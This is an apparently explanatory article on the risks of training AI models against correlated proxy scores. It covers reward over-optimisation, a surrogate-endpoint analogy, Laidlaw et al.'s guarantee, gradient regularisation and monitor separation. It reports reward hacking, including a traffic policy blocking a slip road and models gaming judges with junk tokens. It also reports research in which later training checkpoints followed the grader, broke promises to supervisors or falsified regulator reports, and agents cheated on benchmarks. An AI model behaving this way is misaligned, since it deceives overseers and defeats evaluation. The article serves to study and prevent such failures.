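The developers should also decide in advance when to stop using the score, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result once a team depends on a number. They could suspend it under these conditions:

- **The scores of stored explanations change by more than the usual variation between runs.** The developers stop comparing new averages with old ones until they have validated the changed judge.
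- **The whole interval for the mean residual lies outside the accepted range.** They stop reporting the automated average. In the worked case, the interval from −0.60 to −0.20 lies partly within the accepted 0.3 points, so they would correct the average and collect more labels first.
- **People find too many failures among unflagged explanations.** At the rates in the invented example, 300 unflagged explanations should contain about two failures. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 200 checks, so the developers would stop treating unflagged explanations as safe.
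- **Flagged explanations are no more likely to be inadequate than random ones.** They stop using the flags, even if the average is still accurate.
- **Nobody has rated a fresh sample since the judge or the assistant last changed.** They treat the score as untested for the new combination.

Suspending the score makes the weekly average only slightly less precise. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the 7-point scale, 100 human ratings alone give a 95% interval of ±0.24 points, compared with about ±0.20 when they are combined with a sound score.

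## Why training on a correlated score can fail

Training changes what the assistant writes, whereas comparing, calibrating and monitoring do not. After training, the correlation of 0.60 in the invented example may therefore no longer show how well the score tracks quality.

### A rising score with falling quality

A simplified version of the invented example has a score that depends on only two things. $Q$ is the true quality of an explanation, or how well it states a purpose. $W$ is the amount of purpose-sounding wording, such as "in order to" or "so that you can". In the assistant's current explanations, the two are independent, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the score is

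$$S = Q + \tfrac{4}{3}W$$

The variance of the score is $1 + \tfrac{16}{9} = \tfrac{25}{9}$, so its standard deviation is $\tfrac{5}{3}$. The score's correlation with quality is again $1 / \tfrac{5}{3} = 0.60$.

The developers now train the assistant to get high scores. An extra unit of wording adds 1.33 to the score, so it pays off even if it costs as much as 1.3 units of quality. Suppose the assistant learns to fill every explanation with stock phrases that crowd out useful detail. If $W$ rises by 1 and $Q$ falls by 0.3, the score changes by

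$$-0.3 + \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 1.03$$

In the old explanations, quality was on average 0.36 higher for each extra point of score. A calibration line fitted to them would therefore predict that quality rose by 0.37, but quality fell by 0.30.

The mean residual reveals the problem, because people now rate the new explanations 0.67 lower on average than the calibrated score predicts. Recalculating the correlation would not reveal it. If training shifts every explanation by the same amount, the differences between explanations stay the same, so the correlation is still 0.60.

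Picking the best of several existing explanations is safer than training on the score. Suppose the untrained assistant writes ten explanations of each action and the developers show the user the one with the highest score. If scores and quality follow a bell curve, the chosen explanation will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and its quality will be 0.92 above the mean (0.60 × 1.54). Its wording will be even further above the mean, at 1.23, but quality still improves because all ten candidates come from the population that the correlation describes.

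Developers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether training will improve quality or only change the wording. In the invented editing test, adding empty purpose words raised the score by 14 points but the human rating by only 2, which suggests that training could raise the score without improving quality much.

### The surrogate paradox in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which they measure in place of outcomes that take too long to observe. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure instead of survival. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though patients with better surrogate values usually have better outcomes.

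After a heart attack, people who have many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the extra beats. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial first checked that a drug suppressed them in each patient, then randomly assigned patients to that drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

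In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate, which researchers usually state as four criteria. The invented training run meets only the first three:

| Criterion | Invented training run |
|---|---|
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Yes, the score rises by 1.03 |
| The treatment changes the outcome | Yes, quality falls by 0.30 |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Yes, with a correlation of 0.60 |
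| Among cases with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome | No, at any given score, quality is 0.67 lower after training |

The fourth criterion is the most demanding. If it held, and expected quality rose with the score across the whole range, training that raised every score would necessarily raise average quality. Ratings collected before training can't test this criterion, because it concerns explanations the assistant hasn't written yet. A score that meets the criterion for one training run may fail it for the next, just as a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another.

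The analogy holds because both cases need evidence about the effect of an intervention, which an association in existing data does not provide. However, training adjusts a model many times specifically to raise the score, so it is more likely than a drug to exploit a weakness in the measurement. The effect of training is also faster to check, since developers can have people rate a few hundred new explanations within days, while a survival trial takes months or years.

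### A guarantee for small changes

The less training changes an assistant, the better the correlation measured before training still applies to it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They call a score an *r*-correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true objective is positive across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for the score does worse on the true objective than the base policy.

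This definition excludes scores unrelated to the goal. A score can still meet it and be badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, which is where they expect the trouble to come from. The definition is also narrower than over-optimisation. A model whose quality has fallen from its peak but is still above the base policy's is over-optimised but not yet reward hacking in this sense.

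The guarantee measures change by the chi-squared divergence. If the assistant writes explanation $x$ with probability $p_0(x)$ before training and $p(x)$ afterwards, the divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{(p(x) - p_0(x))^2}{p_0(x)}$$

Suppose one kind of explanation makes up 20% of the invented assistant's output, and training changes only how common that kind is. Raising its share to 40% gives a divergence of 0.25, and raising it to 60% gives a divergence of 1. For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight.

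Let $\Delta S$ and $\Delta Q$ be the changes in average score and quality, and $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_Q$ their standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof is short:

1. Convert score and quality to $z_S$ and $z_Q$, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base policy.
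2. Take the part of the score that quality does not predict, $e = z_S - r z_Q$. Its mean is 0 and its variance is $1 + r^2 - 2r^2 = 1 - r^2$.
3. Training changes the average of $e$ by $\sum_x (p(x) - p_0(x))\,e(x)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$.
4. The same change equals the gain in score minus $r$ times the gain in quality, both in standard deviations. Rearranging gives the theorem.

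At a correlation of 0.60, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.8. If training raises the score by 0.46 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.25, quality rises by at least

$$\frac{0.46 - 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.60} = 0.10$$

At a divergence of 1, the same gain in score gives $(0.46 - 0.8)/0.60$, or −0.57. The theorem then does not guarantee any improvement and allows quality to fall by more than half a standard deviation.

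Sampling error in the correlation also makes the guaranteed gain uncertain. In the invented example, the correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.67. At a divergence of 0.25, the guaranteed gain is 0.06 if the correlation is 0.52 and 0.13 if it is 0.67.

A positive guarantee is hard to get. By the same inequality, the score can rise by at most the square root of the divergence, which is 0.5 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.25. With a correlation of 0.60, the guarantee is positive only if training achieves more than 80% of that maximum. With a correlation of 0.90, the threshold is 44%.

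The guarantee is also conservative. If $Q$ and $W$ follow bell curves, a gentle training run that raises quality by 0.28 and wording by 0.37 raises the score by 0.46 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.24. The theorem guarantees a quality gain of only 0.12, less than half the actual gain. In the harmful run, which has a divergence of about 2, quality falls by 0.30, while the theorem allows a fall of up to 0.84.

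The theorem does not apply if the trained policy does something that the base policy never did. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that, for any correlation below 1, in some cases a policy could improve both score and quality but no policy has a positive guarantee. In other cases, even with a low correlation, maximising the guarantee leads to the best possible policy. Developers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the guarantee will be useful, and have to calculate it for the system they have trained.

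### Five experiments with correlated scores

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in four realistic environments and a simple grid world. In each, the score correlated with the true objective under a sensible base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs; higher is better. The last column shows the best result with a penalty for moving away from the base policy.

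| Environment | Score used in training | True objective | Base policy | No penalty | Best with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed | Short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out political costs | Includes them | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
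| Chatbot | Small reward model | Larger reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training led to reward hacking every time. In the traffic simulation, the program controls a few cars trying to join a motorway among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable score for ordinary driving, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But after training, a controlled car stopped on the slip road and blocked everyone behind it. Cars on the motorway no longer had to let anyone in, so the average speed rose, while the drivers on the slip road never arrived. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under the base policy contained no information about it.

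Policies trained on the same scores with a suitable penalty beat the base policy in all five environments. In three of the realistic environments, Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true objective. The penalised policies achieved 84% of the improvement over the base policy that this direct training produced in traffic control, 86% in insulin dosing and 21% in pandemic policy.

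These results show what a good penalty can achieve, but developers may have trouble finding one. The researchers tried many penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the true objective, which developers can't observe without human ratings. In traffic control, the best penalty gave a median result of −1.15, but the same penalty at a quarter of the strength gave −54.35. In the chatbot experiment, the true objective was a model's output, so the experiment does not show that people would have preferred the penalised chatbot.

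### Curves of over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known early measurements of this effect. Buying enough quality judgements from people would have been far too expensive, so the researchers replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the large model's score as the measure of true quality.

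They used two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, the language model's parameters change so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The researchers measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the optimised model's answers have become. The gain in true quality followed these curves:

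$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and loses its whole gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-*n* quality would peak at $d = 2$, a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers.

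Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to accurately predict results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using a larger language model did not noticeably change where quality peaked.

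They also considered why quality falls. In the simplest case, random error in the score makes gains in quality smaller than the score suggests but never turns them into losses, so it would not explain the fall. True quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the score, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. In the invented example, this fraction is $1 / \tfrac{25}{9}$, the same 0.36 as before.

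Gao and colleagues therefore expect most of the decline to come from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where extra length helps.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were versions of GPT-3, which the researchers did not think could deliberately manipulate a reward model. The setup also left out any difference between what the raters choose and what people really want. In the forum post *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and its comments, leogao separates three gaps: the reward model fits its data imperfectly, it does worse on unfamiliar answers, and the data may not reflect what people intended. The experiment covers the first two. The third arises when a rater accepts a plausible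 but false purpose from the invented assistant.

Later experiments support the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They proved, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as

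$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ \text{KL}\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Moving further from the base policy stops helping once the KL exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their experiments, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gain from choosing among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, though a plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%. A straight line explained only 57.1%.

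Under either curve, additional ratings bring steadily smaller gains. Under the square-root curve, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons adds slightly less than going from 1,000 to 10,000. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences instead of human raters, so the number of human comparisons needed for a given gain could be quite different.

### Benchmarks that don't predict training results

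Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs, but high accuracy is weak evidence that training with that reward model will produce a good model. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that reward models' scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the models trained with those reward models.

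They recommend three changes. The better and worse answers in a pair should differ as little as possible except in correctness, which is the idea behind the edited pairs in the invented example. Each test should compare many good and bad answers instead of a single pair, and the answers should come from several models. All three changes make a benchmark more like training, where a reward model has to judge many kinds of answer, including some that look good but are wrong.

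Kim and colleagues also found that benchmark designs which tracked over-optimisation extremely closely were worse at predicting some other aspects of performance. They therefore advise developers to use the degree of over-optimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks rather than as the goal.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the invented training run, the assistant picks up a habit that happens to raise its score. A more capable model may form an idea of what its grader rewards and act on it, even in situations that never came up in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. A model from late in one training run reasoned about the grader and answered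 4.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The measure is

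$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers the style}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where each rate is how often that copy uses the style. The documents described only what each side preferred, never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

The documents had to contrast the grader's preferences with another party's. When they described only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that others shared it. A model might then adopt the style the grader preferred because it inferred that users preferred it too.

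The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The researchers created conflicts between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, and measured which side the model followed on three neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader more often on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

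A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
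|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would look very honest in a test that it believed rewarded honesty, but the result would be very different if it believed the opposite. Neither result alone would show how much its honesty depended on the grader. The difference was also much larger for the late version on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

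To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, perhaps because the original model already did. In another check, the average grader gap on one coding style was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests.

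The evidence that the gap grew during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the gap grew specifically in conflicts with the grader, which a general change in how the model treats instructions would not easily explain.

Reward-seeking adds a problem that better scores may not solve. Suppose the invented judge model were perfect and the assistant learned to satisfy it. The assistant would write excellent explanations when it expected the judge to read them, but might write worse ones when it expected no check. Human ratings of a random sample would reveal this only if the sample included explanations that the assistant did not expect anyone to assess.

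### Gains from limited optimisation

Training on an imperfect score can still improve a model. In the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, true quality rose before it fell. In all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments, training with a suitable penalty improved on the base policy. In the AutoMetrics experiment, an airline assistant completed more tasks successfully after optimisation against imperfect metrics.

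The gains can be small compared with the possible losses. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, GPT-4o-mini compared answers from trained models with those from the base policy. With the better of two kinds of penalty, it preferred the trained model's answers about 53% of the time in the median run, where 50% would mean no improvement. With the other kind, which developers normally use, the median was 51.5%, but in one of the five runs it was only 12%. A developer who trained only once with that penalty could therefore have got either a modest improvement or a serious failure.

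Whether limited training helps depends largely on how easily the model can raise its score without improving. In the invented example, if training shifts quality and wording in proportion to their weights in the score, quality rises by 0.60 standard deviations for each standard deviation the score rises. But if the model can add stock phrases much more easily than it can state purposes well, even a short training run may lower quality.

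Developers can check whether training improved quality with a short trial run and new human ratings. With three ratings per explanation and a reliability of 0.70, they need about 275 explanations from each version to measure the change in quality to within 0.2 standard deviations. That is precise enough to distinguish the hypothetical fall of 0.30 from no change, and easily from the gain of 0.37 that the calibrated score predicted.

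## Using the score as a penalty or constraint in training

Developers who train on a purpose score usually already have a main objective. In the invented example, the assistant earns a reward of 1 for each task it completes correctly and 0 otherwise, and the developers also want it to explain itself well. The extra term they add to the objective is called a regulariser, which has two meanings here.

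In the more common meaning, a regulariser holds the model near its base policy. If $J(\pi)$ is the average reward of a model with behaviour $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the base policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends only on how much the model has changed, so it discourages a useful new habit as much as a harmful one.

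In the other meaning, the score itself is the regulariser. The developers add the purpose score to the objective so that the assistant doesn't pursue task success at the expense of clear explanations. This term also rewards the model for exploiting the score's errors. A KL penalty limits that exploitation, so many training runs need both.

### Keeping the model where the score is accurate

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* notes that a KL penalty has not been enough on its own to prevent reward hacking, and a strong penalty also limits what the model can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose steering training towards behaviour for which the score is accurate, however far that behaviour is from the base policy.

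Their argument starts from pairs of nearly identical answers. If the true quality of answers changes smoothly, two answers that mean almost the same thing should get similar scores. When a judge gives them very different scores, at least one score is wrong. Training that avoids such sharp peaks in the score should therefore avoid some of its errors. The method penalises the steepness of the average score $J$ as the model's parameters $\phi$ change:

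$$\max_\phi\ J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

One experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to solve school mathematics problems. A judge model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5, and this score was the reward. The table shows how many test problems the trained models actually solved.

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
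|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regulariser | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a regulariser, the larger model lost almost all of its ability to solve the problems. The smaller model's accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising, because the model had begun to fill its answers with brackets and new HTML tags that made the judge's scores unreliable. The steepness of the score increased as this began, so developers could monitor steepness as a warning sign without human ratings.

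Gradient regularisation also did better than a KL penalty when the reward came from a model trained on preferences. With gradient regularisation, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. GPT-4.1-Nano supplied the training preferences and also judged the final answers, so this result does not show which answers people would have preferred.

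A second method suggests that distance from the base policy is only part of the problem. It keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the reference model with the current one, which lets the model drift much further over time. On a summarisation task, this raised a small model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and weakening an ordinary KL penalty did not produce the same gain. Again, a larger reward model judged the outputs in place of people.

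Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour answers in a region where the score is smooth but wrong. They did not see this in their experiments, but the judge in the invented example could have this fault, because it gives higher scores to longer explanations and to purpose words of almost any kind. Such a broad preference need not produce sharp peaks in the score, so the method might not correct it.

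### Three ways to add the score

Let $\hat H$ be the calibrated score of one explanation on the raters' 7-point scale, and $\bar H(\pi)$ its average over everything the model writes. The simplest way to use it is a weighted bonus:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + \lambda \bar H(\pi)$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, raising the average score by one point adds as much to the training objective as raising task success by 10 percentage points. The bonus for another point is the same at a score of 6 as at 3, so training keeps raising the score until a further rise would reduce task success by more than the bonus offsets. Stock phrases can raise the score with almost no loss of task success.

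A capped bonus stops paying at a chosen level $c$:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\min(\hat H, c)\right]$$

If the cap is 5, the assistant gets more reward for raising an explanation's score from 4 to 5, but no more for raising it from 5 to 6. Some explanations below the cap may be good ones that the judge underrates, and training still rewards the assistant for rewriting them in the style the judge scores highly.

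The developers can also leave task success as the only objective and require a minimum average score:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar H(\pi) \ge c$$

In practice, they use a bonus whose weight changes after every update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(c - \bar H)\right\}$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast it changes. With a target of 5 and an $\eta$ of 0.05, an average of 4.6 raises the weight by 0.02, and an average of 5.2 lowers it by 0.01. The weight falls to zero if the average stays above 5 without the bonus. If the main objective pulls the other way, for example because shorter explanations leave more room for the task, the weight should settle at about the level needed to keep the average at 5.

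| Form | Pressure on the score | When the pressure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted bonus | Constant | Never |
| Capped bonus | Constant below the cap | When an explanation reaches the cap |
| Constraint with adaptive weight | Grows while the average is too low and shrinks while it is too high | When the average stays above the target without help |

An assistant can meet a constraint on its average score while still giving some poor explanations. If half its explanations score 6 and half score 4, the average meets a target of 5. A bonus based on each explanation's score, capped at 5, would still reward the assistant for improving the weaker half, so it suits developers who care most about avoiding bad explanations.

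A cap or a target limits how far training pushes the score, but the model can still reach that limit without improving quality. In the invented run where the model filled explanations with stock phrases, the score rose by 1.03 and quality fell by 0.30. If training had stopped halfway, quality would still have fallen by 0.15. The developers can reduce this risk by adding the mean residual from recent human ratings to the average score before they compare it with the target. Wording that raises the score but not the ratings then no longer helps meet the target.

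### Choosing the target in constrained RLHF

Moskovitz and colleagues addressed the choice of target in 2023 for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained language models on several rewards at once and looked for each reward's proxy point, the level beyond which raising it no longer improves quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of the method with a single reward model:

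1. Train a model to maximise the reward, with no KL penalty.
2. Plot a trusted measure of quality against the reward and find where quality peaks.
3. Train again from the base policy. This time, the objective is to stay close to the base policy, and the constraint is that the reward must reach the level found in step 2.

An adaptive weight enforces the constraint. The reward must equal the target, so the weight can become negative to lower a reward that exceeds it.

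Moskovitz and colleagues reported that keeping each reward within its useful range improved performance on their evaluation measure. They also found that the proxy points depend on how the rewards correlate. A target measured for the purpose score alone may therefore be wrong once developers add a reward for brevity.

The method needs a trusted measure of quality, which for the invented assistant means human ratings. It also needs a first training run that deliberately continues too long, which is practical when training is short. The target is specific to one model and one judge, so developers have to find it again when either changes.

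### Penalties that need no ratings

Developers can avoid human ratings by penalising inconsistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) derives such penalties from theorems about rational choice and applies them to a model's answers to artificial problems. One uses de Finetti's theorem on coherent probabilities. Another uses Afriat's theorem, which gives the conditions under which a set of choices could have come from maximising a fixed utility function. A third tests whether a single set of beliefs and preferences could explain all the model's choices under uncertainty, as subjective expected utility theory requires.

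To illustrate the first kind of penalty, suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a user will open a contract this week and a 50% probability that the user will not. Someone who bet at those odds would pay \$1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays \$1, and so would lose 20 cents whatever happened. The nearest coherent probabilities are 60% and 40%. If the penalty is the sum of the squared distances to them, it is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. The penalty is zero when the model's two probabilities add up to 100%.

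The penalties in the paper are zero if and only if the model's behaviour fits the relevant standard of rationality. Because the theorems give necessary and sufficient conditions, a penalty of zero means that no further test of the same data could show a violation. This is a much stronger guarantee than any correlation with human ratings gives, but it applies to rationality rather than to the quality that people rate.

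Coherence does not restrict the model's goals. An assistant that always preferred to hide its mistakes could make perfectly consistent choices and incur no penalty. It could also assign coherent probabilities to events and still cite false purposes for its actions. The paper therefore presents these penalties as an addition to other training signals. For the invented assistant, they might catch contradictory statements about what a user wants, but they could not replace the purpose score.

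### Keeping a monitoring score out of training

When a score is used in training, a model can learn to remove the signs of a failure that the score detects without fixing the failure itself. A score that works well as a monitor is still a tempting training signal because it already finds the failures that developers want to remove.

Training on the invented purpose score could make the monitor miss more inadequate explanations. Suppose the raw scores of these explanations are normally distributed, with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 16. Flagging scores below 36 then catches about 70% of them, or 140 out of 200 a week. If training teaches the assistant to add empty purpose words, which raised scores by 14 points in the editing test, the same threshold catches only about 35%, or 70 a week. The drop in flags would look like progress even though the number of inadequate explanations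 had not changed.

Developers who think it wasteful to detect a failure and not train against it can act on a monitor's flags without rewarding the assistant for a good score. If the flags show that explanations of deleted emails are poor, developers can write better examples, train on those, and check whether the monitor flags fewer failures. The monitor remains informative because the assistant was never rewarded for passing it.

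This separation weakens if developers try many versions of the assistant and always keep the one with the best monitoring score. Selecting versions this way also optimises the score, though much less efficiently than training does. Developers should use another score or human ratings to choose between versions.

Keeping a monitor separate from training also requires careful engineering. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally trained against Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought (its written reasoning) in about 8% of training episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. So besides having a policy against training on a monitor, developers should check the training code and logs to confirm that neither the monitor's score nor the text it reads affects the reward.

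### A favourable case with several benchmarks

Optimising imperfect scores can work well when the scores are varied and the checks are separate from them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy and following instructions hidden in data. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again.

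The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ numbers and takes the $n$th root, so an agent had to make progress on every benchmark to score above zero. For example, if a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero.

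The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues checked these gains in several ways:

- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never saw it or its results. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- **Open-ended audits.** A tool called Petri had one language model invent multi-turn scenarios to provoke the failure and then score the worst behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.
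- **Larger models.** The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- **General ability.** The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- **Cheating.** Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, mostly agents that reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these became a reported result.

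The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for the audits and the larger models, so it was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen method. They did not use the audits to select anything in this part of the study. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the agents closed 65% of the gap, but they optimised the audit score directly, so this result is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

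Varied benchmarks seem to have been essential. When agents optimised for only one benchmark for hidden instructions, they closed 70.9% of the gap on it, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% on a third. In a similar test with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, gains on one benchmark again barely carried over to others. Some methods had just taught the model to refuse more, and one such model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusal, which required models to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, ruled these methods out.

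The check on general ability used samples too small to establish a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods passed it, although their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. A residual test with too few labels has the same weakness.

Pushing the scores higher also brought smaller returns. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in audits on a 10-point scale where lower is better. A method near the middle of the ranking lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. The worst method with a positive training score made the model more deceptive, at 8.1. These results cover only four methods for each of two failures, so the exact shape of the relationship is uncertain.

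The main gap in the evidence is that a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both ran and scored the main audits, and people did not rate the trained models' behaviour. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study shows that training on several imperfect scores can produce improvements beyond those scores, at least for failures that benchmarks already measure well. The agents may do worse on failures that benchmarks measure poorly. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three such projects at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the intent of a task when a metric was used as a proxy for it.

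### Checkpoints and a stopping rule

A good score at the end of training is not enough to justify releasing a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the final system with human judgements that played no part in training, as well as with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Developers can learn more by starting these checks during training:

1. **Train a comparison run without the score.** Use the same tasks and the same number of updates. Explanations may improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to the score.
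2. **Try several weights.** The developers in the invented example could try 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The best weight is the one that people's ratings favour, not the one with the highest score.
3. **Hold a second score out of training.** It should come from a different model and prompt, and the developers should check it against human ratings first. They should not use it to choose the weight.
4. **Collect blind human ratings at fixed checkpoints.** Mix explanations from every run so that raters cannot tell where each came from. Include some from ordinary use, in case the assistant behaves differently when it expects a test.
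5. **Write down the stopping rule before training starts.** For example, stop if the human average falls at least 0.2 points below its best earlier value, or if the score rises at two checkpoints in a row and the human average does not.

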